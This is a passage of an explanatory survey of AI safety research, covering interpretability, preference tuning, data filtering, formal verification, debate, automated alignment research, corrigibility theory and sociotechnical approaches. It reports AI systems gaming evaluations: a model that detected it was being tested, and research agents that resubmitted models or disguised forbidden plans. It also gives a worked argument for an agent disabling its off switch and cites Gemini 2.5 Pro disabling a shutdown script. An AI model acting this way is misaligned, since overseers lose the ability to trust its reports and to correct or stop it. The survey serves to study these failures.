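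A small part of the representation was almost entirely responsible for making a concept reportable. Anthropic adds that when the researchers blocked this part of the activations, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

The lens also produced findings relevant to safety. During alignment tests, it sometimes picked up "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had otherwise stayed hidden. In a model trained to write malicious code, it picked up "secretly" and "trick". It also showed that, after post-training, the model's reactions to a user, such as concern for safety, began to appear while the model was still reading the user's message.

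The basic lens finds only concepts that have a one-token name, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. The researchers think it captures the underlying structure only approximately. Outside scrutiny is still thin. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, after several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their queries. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a small reproduction on an open model and concludes that the finding does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

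Pragmatists can point out that the lens is useful even though it covers a small fraction of what the network represents. But the work began with a question about brains and later produced an auditing tool, which is how defenders of curiosity-driven research expect good tools to emerge.

### Control

Most research in the control family aims to align models through training. In a narrower agenda called AI control, researchers look for ways to use a model safely if that training has failed.

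The largest part of that effort is tuning by feedback. Companies usually begin with a pretrained model that continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. They first train it on examples of good answers, then on people's preferences among its own answers.

#### How preference tuning works

For each prompt, the model produces two answers, and a rater chooses the better one. The rater may be a person or another AI model. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score, *r*. It treats the difference between two scores as a prediction about the rater:

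probability that the rater prefers A to B = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A scores two points more. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. With the two-point difference, it is 0.13 if the rater chose A and 2.13 if the rater chose B, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

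The reward model can then score any number of new answers without a rater. The language model produces answers, and training adjusts it to increase the average value of

*r*(answer) − β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is a positive number that the developers choose. The second term makes it costly for the model to drift far from where it started. Without it, the model could find strange answers that the reward model scores highly but no person would like.

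Many developers now use a shorter route, called direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. The change in the model's own probabilities takes the place of the score. The loss for a pair in which the rater preferred A is

−log σ(β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B)))

This falls when training makes A more likely relative to B than it was before.

Both methods teach a model what raters choose. If raters prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, the model learns to flatter. Raters do not penalize mistakes they cannot see.

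#### Rules, characters and barriers

Pairs of answers convey values only indirectly, so some developers write the values down. A constitution or model specification describes in ordinary language how a model should behave. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model judges answers against the written principles, and its judgements serve as feedback. Arb Research notes that researchers can also measure how often and how badly a model departs from a written standard.

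Character training aims to give a model dispositions such as honesty and empathy, on the theory that training selects among the model's possible personalities. On this theory, emergent misalignment may happen because training on one kind of bad behaviour shifts the whole personality.

Inoculation prompting is one response to that problem. If some training examples show a model cheating on a programming task, researchers add an instruction to cheat to those prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. This is meant to teach the model to cheat when asked, while making it less likely to learn that it is the kind of system that cheats. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) lists three papers on the method. The title of one, by Nevan Wichers and colleagues, gives its finding: "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment".

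Gurnee and colleagues used their work on the Jacobian lens to develop another indirect method. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Although they did not train it to act on those principles, it behaved better in ordinary tasks where nobody interrupted it. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" had begun to appear in the lens during those tasks, and when the team removed them, most of the improvement disappeared. This is unusually good evidence about why a control method worked, because the team tested the supposed cause directly.

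Safeguards add other software around a model without changing the model itself. Classifiers and monitors check for harmful requests and answers while the model is in use, and some researchers also monitor the model's written reasoning. The theory of change in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) is that enough strong layers can prevent harm even if the model itself has weaknesses.

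These agendas all rest on the assumption that people can correct a finished model well enough without rebuilding it. Those that rely on training depend on a good deal more. Arb Research lists the same long chain of assumptions for iterative alignment and inoculation prompting. Among them are that the model has learned roughly human concepts, that training has not produced an inner system with goals of its own, and that teaching a model what people want will also teach it to avoid what they don't want. Another is that alignment is "a superficial feature". If so, it should be easy to add.

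#### How deep post-training goes

A superficial feature may also be easy to remove. Samyak Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that further training rarely changes a model's capabilities and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" around them. If they are right, a tuned model can look safe while retaining everything dangerous it learned in pretraining.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, one of the strongest post-training safeguards, as a way to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Circuit breaking trains small additional sets of weights at several layers (six in this case) to scramble the model's activations when it processes dangerous material and leave them nearly unchanged when it processes harmless text.

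The safeguard worked well at first, and on multiple-choice questions it did better than removing material about biological threats from the training data. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents. None of the articles were about biological threats. Earlier attempts at such safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps of further training.

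The experiment matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its weights private can stop users from retraining the model and can monitor what they ask it, so a wrapper that nobody can remove may be good enough. The experiment also concerned facts about biology, and a model's honesty or restraint might be either more or less deeply rooted than such knowledge.

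But private weights do not solve the problem that appeared in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. The company controlled everything, and its tests still gave a false 0% because the model detected that it was being tested. A developer that tunes a model and judges it only by its behaviour may be unable to tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only in tests.

### Data

Because post-training may change a model only superficially, researchers in the data family intervene earlier. They study what a model should learn from and change that material before the model is trained on it. They assume that early learning is hard to undo, so a model that never learned something dangerous will be safer than one trained not to reveal it.

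#### Why data became a group in 2025

Arb Research lists "Better data" among the new sections of its 2025 review but gives no specific reason for adding it. The reviewers were reorganising the list by type of solution, and they probably added the section because work on data clearly forms one type, since it changes what goes into training, whatever danger it addresses.

There was also more data work to list. O'Brien and colleagues report that several leading developers had begun to say publicly that they filter pretraining text for harmful content, though none gave precise details of what they removed or whether it worked. Other researchers were publishing open experiments on small models at about the same time. Post-training safeguards also kept failing against people who could retrain a model, which gave data work a specific safety problem to address.

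Arb Research keeps its agenda for reducing harm from open-weight models separate from the new group. The agenda is based mainly on changes to pretraining data, and Arb Research explains it with the phrase "deep ignorance."

#### A filtering experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without. To avoid working with truly dangerous information, they used a public set of questions about related but fairly harmless biology, and treated knowledge of the answers as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

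The training text went through a two-stage filter. The first stage used a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the sensitive topics. It flagged any document containing at least two of those terms, and more than 91% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checked the flagged ones so that harmless biology could stay in the training data. Together, the two stages added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

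The researchers compared several combinations. In the strictest, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. In another, they did the same for the main body of text but used the classifier in the final stage of pretraining, which uses more specialised material. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

| | No filter | Keywords only | Keywords, with classifier in final stage |
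|---|---|---|---|
| Main-stage documents removed | None | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Final-stage documents removed | None | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Biothreat questions, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Biothreat questions, options not shown together | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

Guessing scores about 25% on the biothreat questions. The filtered models scored somewhat above that on multiple choice, but no better than chance when they could not compare the options. Their advantage on multiple choice may partly reflect skill at taking tests. The team had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, but some clues may have remained.

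The models lost little else that the tests could detect. The strictest filter lowered the general knowledge score by 1.7 percentage points and the four-test average by half a point. With the classifier in the final stage, the average rose, but nearly all of the gain came from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering helps. The team warns that removing so many documents could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. The filtering presumably also removed some useful biology, since the keyword filter cannot tell a weapons paper from a vaccine paper that uses the same terms.

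Filtering proved much harder to reverse than circuit breaking. The filtered models still resisted after the team retrained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The post-training safeguards withstood less than a tenth as much. Retraining on encyclopedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores.

The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Someone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think assembling good material would be harder, because the biology questions and similar sets cost over $200,000 to make, according to their creators. Nobody has established how far that would hold back a determined group.

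Filtering also did not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and gave the tested models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking still failed to answer. The two methods therefore cover different weaknesses, and a model with both was generally the most robust. Even that combination stopped working when the team both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

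All these results come from small models that had not been trained as assistants and were tested on one subject. It is not yet known whether filtering works as well for larger models, which may be able to piece together missing facts from the remaining data.

#### Adding material

Filtering removes data, but much of the research in this family adds data, such as synthetic data for alignment, or checks it. Some researchers try to get better ratings from people, since preference tuning can be no better than the ratings it learns from.

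Adding text to training data can backfire. In the same project, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching models false biology as well as filtering out sensitive papers. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite those papers with errors, subtle in one version and wild in another, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on the biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess, and that thousands of separately invented errors did not produce a coherent false belief.

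Defence against data poisoning deals with examples that somebody else adds to the training data. An attacker might plant text that makes a model behave normally until it meets a particular trigger. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes that companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything a model is trained on, and audit both the behaviour and the internals of the trained model. With the record, a company can filter out poisoned examples before training, or return to the saved data when an audit finds something odd. The audits are a form of understanding work, and work in the data family depends on them to check whether its filters have missed anything.

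#### Stories about AI

Pretraining text also includes a lot of writing about AI, much of it fiction and argument about machines that turn against people. Researchers study hyperstition because they worry that a model learns from this writing how AI systems behave and may then behave the same way.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports experimental evidence for this. Models trained on more text about misaligned AI ended up less aligned. Other models, given extra synthetic examples of AI systems acting well when the stakes were high, became notably more aligned. The effects persisted after post-training, which consisted of training on example answers followed by direct preference optimisation. This persistence is evidence for the family's central assumption.

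It also helps answer a serious objection to data filtering. Two groups, led by Pratyush Maini and Kenneth Li, filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. If so, developers who relied on filtering would be making their models less safe.

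O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works better for knowledge than for dispositions, which fits the results so far. Technical facts about a virus are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove them. Rudeness, or willingness to help with a harmful request, requires no special knowledge and can come from almost anywhere. For dispositions, *Alignment Pretraining* suggests adding good examples instead, which does not require developers to filter out discussion of AI.

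## Safer architectures, scalable oversight, theory and sociotechnical work

Research on filtering, tuning and monitoring starts from language models much like those that companies sell today. Researchers in the other four families study AI that developers would have to build differently, work that is too hard for people to check, agents in general, and the people and institutions around an AI. They have fewer experiments to cite, so their conclusions depend more on whether their arguments are sound.

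### Safer architectures

Researchers in this family assume that people can say in advance what makes a design safe, and that the resulting AI can still compete with ordinary AI. Arb Research lists three agendas in the family. Brain-like AGI depends on a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet, but guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI are more definite plans.

The case for safety guarantees starts from the limits of testing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They compare AI with bridges, where a better theory of engineering cut the share that collapsed within a decade from about a quarter in the 1870s to under 0.4%. Test results can also stop applying when conditions change. A self-driving car may complete a million miles safely and then do worse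 once other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

#### How a guarantee works

Suppose an AI proposes settings for a power grid. A guaranteed-safe system could handle each proposal as follows.

1. A world model describes mathematically how the settings, the weather and demand affect the load on each line. It includes what the engineers are unsure about.
2. A safety specification states which results are acceptable. It might require the chance of an overload in the next hour to stay below one in a million.
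3. The AI proposes its settings. Nobody has to understand how it chose them.
4. A verifier tries to prove that the settings meet the specification in the world model. If a full proof is out of reach, it may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm.
5. The settings take effect only if the verifier succeeds. Otherwise, a simple backup controller takes over.

Checking a proof can be much easier than finding it. Engineers can show that a system will settle down by finding a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that keeps falling until the system comes to rest, as a pendulum's energy does under friction. This function may be very hard to find, but once engineers have it, they don't need to follow every possible future of the system to check that it always falls. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a programme she directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann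 describes a newer version of this approach in which an AI searches and a small, trusted program checks what it finds.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, as do models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The top level uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

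They rank specifications in a similar way. Engineers routinely write the easier ones, such as a rule that a robot must not collide with anything. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

Liu and Michaud plan to use a different method, turning what a network has learned into code that people can verify. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small example. An automated method turned a trained network's procedure for adding numbers into a Python program. The researchers then translated it into Dafny, a language for verification, and proved that it adds any numbers correctly, including numbers the network never saw in training.

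*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that this method also limits what a system can do, because some skills are hard to write down. A physicist could program a rule for steering a rocket, but not the exact process they use to recognise their mother.

#### From the model to the world

A proof applies to the symbols in a model, not to the physical world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that proofs therefore can't provide strong guarantees about AI. Its main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the physical landing or the effects of a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20%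 of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. They give a simple formula for doing this. Suppose a plan has *n* steps, and the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If the plan provably meets the specification in the model, it meets it in the real world with probability of at least

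(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% for a thousand steps but about 37% for a million. For 99% confidence over a million steps, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million.

The proof therefore carries over to the world, but only with an allowance for the model's error, ε, which the proof can't provide and someone has to estimate from observation. Changing conditions make this estimate difficult, as they do testing. The limit on error also has to hold for the steps the AI actually chooses. A model may be accurate on average but badly wrong in a few unusual situations, and an AI that searches through many plans for one that passes the verifier could easily end up in one of them.

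One remedy is to make the model deliberately conservative. It can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier then has to show that the plan is safe in every case. The model then doesn't need an accurate theory of human behaviour, but fewer useful plans will pass as the list grows.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI must predict the world well to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That seems right, but people might not be able to audit such a model, because it might exist only as billions of numbers inside the AI. They concede that more accurate models may be harder to understand, at least when the models are of people. Their better point is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model those assumptions are at least written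 down.

The strength of the objection depends on what people want to prove. The post argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. A reader answered that the proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. This needs a list of forbidden products and a good model of one machine, which is far more feasible than modelling human biology.

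ARIA's programme has moved towards these narrower cases. It originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled a planned project to develop specialised AI for this because he now expected ordinary models to have many of the necessary abilities soon. By May 2026, Ammann had moved the project's £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. She also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely than before.

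The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where there is encouraging evidence. In an earlier American programme, a formally verified operating system core withstood sustained attack, including on a helicopter with people aboard. The gap between a formal model and the real thing is also smallest for software, because software is itself made of symbols.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* criticizes the larger plan but broadly supports using AI to write verified software. It denies that this can replace work on AI safety, and argues that building verified tools instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive. ARIA's new plan answers part of this criticism by using the capable models that companies are building anyway.

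#### Scientist AI

Scientist AI would be a powerful predictor with no goals of its own. It would estimate what is true and what would happen after a given action. Arb Research lists several uses for it, including scientific research and checking the actions that other AIs propose.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, outline a way to build such a predictor. It would keep many theories *T* of how the world works, and weight each by its probability given the data *D*. The probability that an action causes harm is then a weighted average:

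P(harm | action, *D*) = sum over all *T* of P(harm | action, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

Suppose the predictor assigns probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% to three theories, under which an action's chance of harm is zero, 1% and 50% respectively. The weighted average is 0.59%. If the limit is 0.1%, the predictor blocks the action, even though the chance of harm is zero under the most probable theory. An ordinary network that had settled on that theory would have allowed the action.

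Nobody can do this calculation exactly for realistic problems, because there are far too many theories. Researchers hope that neural networks can approximate it, with smaller errors given more computing power.

A more basic weakness of the plan is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. Supporters can reply that some people will build agents anyway, and that an independent predictor would help catch the dangerous ones. This reply is reasonable as long as the predictor predicts the consequences of an action at least as well as the agent that proposed it.

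### Scalable oversight

Preference tuning depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers in scalable oversight study what to do when raters can't, for example because an AI has written a proof that would take an expert months to check. They study the supervisor, the AI assistants and the supervised system together. They assume that judging an answer can be made easier than producing it, and that the supervisor's abilities can keep growing along with the system's.

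#### Debate

Suppose two AIs debate whether a large program has a security flaw, before a judge who knows less than either of them.

1. One debater says the program is safe, and the other says it is not.
2. The critic points to the part that handles passwords.
3. The defender replies that this part rejects any password that is too long.
4. The critic answers that the check fails for one particular input, and gives the line number.
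5. The judge reads that line and decides who is right.

The judge never has to read the whole program. Training rewards the winner, so each debater benefits from exposing the other's false claims. According to Arb Research, the theory of change is that it should ultimately be easier to argue convincingly for true claims than for false ones.

This might not be so, because a debater could give an argument with hundreds of steps, one of them wrong, and its opponent might know the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. A judge would then have no good reason to believe the honest debater. Better rules might help, such as making debaters lose if they rely on claims they can't break down into parts the judge can check. Some theorists work on this kind of problem. But stricter rules also exclude true answers that have no short justification. Arb Research's summary of the agenda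 describes its aims as "necessary but probably not sufficient" for safe AGI.

#### Weak-to-strong generalization

Researchers can't yet run experiments in which people supervise an AI much more capable than themselves, so they use a weak model to supervise a stronger one and see how much the stronger model learns.

First, they train the weak model on correct answers to a task and measure its accuracy. The weak model then labels new questions, with some mistakes, and the researchers train the strong model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. The result is the performance gap recovered:

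PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%. The gap is 20 points and the strong model recovered 12 of them, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 60%. A PGR of zero means the strong model did no better than the weak one. The strong model can do better because it may already be able to do the task, so that even imperfect labels are enough to show what people want.

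PGR depends on how well the copy trained on correct answers scores. If that copy had scored 90%, the same strong model would have had a PGR of only 40%. A strong model with a high PGR can also still make many mistakes, and the average does not show whether it has copied the mistakes its teacher makes most consistently.

The harder problem is that researchers need the correct answers to calculate a PGR, and nobody has those answers in the situation they care about, where people supervise a much more capable AI. The experiments are useful if a weak model's mistakes resemble those of human supervisors, but people may well make different mistakes, especially when the AI has learned what impresses them.

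#### When AI does the research

The Shallow review's heading "make AI solve it" includes oversight, as well as AI that explains the parts of other models or does safety research itself. An AI that invents a better training method counts under this heading even if people can easily check that the method works.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this kind of research on ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including flattery, deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They contrasted these with problems such as scalable oversight, where success is hard to judge.

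For each problem, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and its teammates' results, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any score. Another copy of Opus 4.8 rejected the method if its code used test data or took training answers from a more capable model. Otherwise, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

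The score was similar to a PGR. For each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one had been closed, so an improvement from 60% to 80% counted as 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. That mean falls to zero if even one benchmark fails to improve, which discouraged the agents from fixing one symptom and ignoring the rest. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

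On all ten problems, the agents' top method improved the model's results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also transferred to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people.

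The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise an idea after seeing its score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat. More surprisingly, human guidance made no clear difference. The 30 searches that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

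The researchers found 39 cases of cheating by agents in 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the study's reported methods came from a cheating attempt. But Opus 4.8 made the final decision on suspicious cases, so the figure includes only cheating that it could recognise in copies of itself.

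In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result, which needed only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% in an automated alignment audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten problems that Sonnet was trying to fix.

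*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, explains why success on such problems may not extend to the hardest ones. Even if an AI doing the research isn't attempting sabotage, its work may contain serious errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. People would then release a misaligned system believing they had solved the problem. This is worse than an obvious failure, which would give them a reason to stop.

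Chen and colleagues avoid the danger by using benchmarks fixed in advance, and acknowledge that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. They want AI to help with that research too, for instance by predicting new kinds of failure and writing tests for them. But someone still has to decide whether those tests measure the right thing. Debate and other forms of oversight would have to help with that decision, so automated research cannot simply replace them.

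### Theory

Theorists ask what must be true of any intelligent agent. They assume that definitions and mathematical models can capture features that will still matter when the technology changes. Researchers in agent foundations, for example, try to define words like "agency", "goal" and "optimisation" precisely enough to prove things about them. Some results may be negative. If researchers proved that no agent could have two particular desirable properties at once, people would know not to try to build one that did.

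#### Why an agent might resist shutdown

Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In theory, an agent that pursues a goal is unlikely to be corrigible by default.

1. The agent chooses the action that it expects to advance its goal the most.
2. It can advance the goal more while it is running than after a shutdown.
3. It knows that people might switch it off.
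4. It can prevent this at a cost smaller than the loss it expects from a shutdown.
5. Its goal gives no value to letting people switch it off.

The agent will therefore prevent the shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 points, a shutdown is worth nothing, and people have a 30% chance of using the switch. The agent can expect 70 points if it leaves the switch alone and 98 if it disables the switch for a 2-point penalty.

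Changing the fifth premise by rewarding the agent for shutting down works only if the reward is the right size for the task. With a reward of *S*, leaving the switch alone is worth 70 + 0.3*S*, which is better than the 98 from disabling it when *S* is above about 93. But if *S* is much more than 100, the agent does better by provoking people into switching it off. If finishing the task becomes worth 200 points, an agent with a shutdown reward of 95 will disable the switch again.

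Designers could try to make the reward for shutting down always equal to what the agent would have gained by continuing. The agent would then have no reason to disable the switch or to provoke people into using it. But it would also have no reason to keep the switch working, or to include one in any AI it helped build.

Another answer is to make the agent unsure what people want. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of gaining its user 10 points and a 40% chance of losing the user 10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2. If the user knows which is true and can stop a bad plan, letting the user decide has an expected value of 6. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the off switch working, because the user's decision gives it information.

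This advantage can disappear as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 points. If the user makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, deferring is worth only 9.4, so the agent overrules the user. That might be right by the agent's own estimate, but people want an off switch for cases where that estimate is wrong.

Both answers show that corrigibility is possible in simple cases but easy to lose when something changes. The argument may not apply to current AI, because a language model may not consistently pursue any goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script because of conflicting instructions, although its behaviour looked like what the argument predicts. The first premise may become more accurate as companies train models to complete longer tasks with less help.

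#### Concepts, learning and rare failures

Any plan to give an AI a goal relies on the AI understanding that goal as people do. Research on natural abstractions, associated with John Wentworth, concerns when two minds will form concepts that can be translated from one to the other. The hope is that there are only a few good ways to summarise the world, so that very different minds will find much the same ones. If so, researchers might locate the part of an AI that represents its goal and replace it with the AI's own concept of what its users value.

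The experiment that swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" inside Claude gives this some support, since researchers found a concept, replaced it, and saw a predictable effect. But a sport is an easy case, because even people who speak the same language disagree about what is fair or harmful. There may be no single human concept of fairness or harm for the AI's concept to match.

Vanessa Kosoy's more ambitious learning-theoretic agenda aims for a mathematical theory of agents that would cover both humans and the AIs people would want, and define what it means for the two to be aligned. The theory would also specify what a training process must do to produce such an AI.

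Other theorists study what a trained network will do in cases too rare for testing to find. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion answers, a test of a million answers has only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. Researchers working on heuristic explanations want to estimate such risks from a formal account of how the network works, with predictions at least as accurate as those from sampling. This target is definite enough for others to tell whether they have reached it.

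The main objection to theory is that it may describe agents that nobody will build. A proof about a perfectly rational agent might reveal little about a network that learned from a large part of the internet. Theorists can answer that today's networks may not last either, and that methods tied to them could fail when designs change. Their ideas are also sometimes used elsewhere. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues cite Kosoy's mathematics in explaining how a world model could allow for everything a person might do. This is encouraging, but it is far from evidence that theoretical work has made an AI safer.

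### Sociotechnical work

Researchers in this family assume that an AI and the people, institutions and other AIs around it can interact in ways that lead to bad outcomes, even if each AI does what its designers intended. For example, two AIs that each serve their own user perfectly might get into a harmful conflict that neither user wanted.

Arb Research lists game theory, auditing tools and pluralistic alignment, which would have AI reflect more people's values. It also lists an agenda that would derive an AI's rules from the kind of agreement citizens might reach about how to live together.

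#### Combining what people want

An AI that serves many people has to balance their preferences. Suppose two groups must agree on how cautious an AI should be before either can use it. Each group scores two possible rules, and failing to agree scores zero.

| | First group | Second group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Compromise | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |

Adding the scores favours the strict rule, while multiplying them favours the compromise. Multiplication, which is the basis of a standard solution to bargaining problems, gives more weight to a group that would otherwise get very little. Its ranking also doesn't depend on the scale each group uses. If the second group multiplied all its scores by five, the sums would be 14 and 25, so the compromise would win by addition too. The products would be 45 and 100, so the compromise would still win by multiplication.

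In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues warn that formal methods like these cannot answer the underlying moral questions. Someone still has to decide who gets a say, how to measure their preferences, and how to combine them. They want institutions that let people negotiate these choices, and experiments on which forms of deliberation lead to lasting agreement.

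#### Three meanings of "sociotechnical"

Curtis and colleagues use "sociotechnical" to mean viewing AI as part of a larger system that includes people. Nearly any topic can fit this definition, and their 15 proposals include interpretability, legal liability, support for whistleblowers and AI tools to reduce political polarisation. The broad definition suited them because they wanted to bring together researchers with different priorities, including some in safety and ethics who usually work apart.

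The talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* uses "sociotechnical" for problems that would remain even if someone solved alignment. One is that companies will spend too little on safety, because it is expensive and a company that pays for it shares the benefit with everyone else. The speaker also doubts that existing laws and customs would be enough if everyone woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow. The speaker wanted more of the audience, who already worked on technical safety, to support governance.

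For Ammann, sociotechnical work means fitting one particular technology into society. Her programme needs fair ways to choose safety specifications and institutions that can oversee the results. It must also give outsiders good reason to trust a proof, and regulators must be able to tell that the proof applies to the system actually in use. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme sought economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists for this work.

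The three meanings of "sociotechnical" differ because each starts from a different problem. Curtis and colleagues wanted separate research communities to cooperate, the speaker wanted to show alignment researchers what their work leaves out, and Ammann needs people to be able to use the tools she is funding. A search for "sociotechnical" research will therefore turn up a study of polarisation, an argument for giving up some uses of AI, and a method for sharing proofs without revealing secrets.

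Sociotechnical research is easier to separate from governance in principle than in practice. Governance determines who may build or use an AI, what they owe to others, and who can enforce these rules. Sociotechnical research studies or designs the system in which those decisions take effect. For example, a law that makes a company liable for harm is governance, while a record-keeping system that shows which AI caused the harm is sociotechnical work. Curtis and colleagues include both, and make governance one of their three main areas. The Shallow review leaves policy out, so it covers only part of what Curtis and colleagues call sociotechnical.

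#### Whether alignment should come first

A sceptic could say that all this is premature, because it hardly matters whose values developers choose until they can reliably give an AI anyone's values. Consultation may also change nothing. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all run or paid for public deliberation about AI, but Curtis and colleagues warn that such exercises risk "democracy washing" unless the participants have real power over decisions.

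The speaker in *Sociotechnical AI safety* replies that companies will not wait for alignment to be finished. A badly aligned AI is of little use, so companies have little reason to release it, but as alignment improves, the AI becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy. The speaker imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. One owner might accept that risk, but if a million owners did so independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

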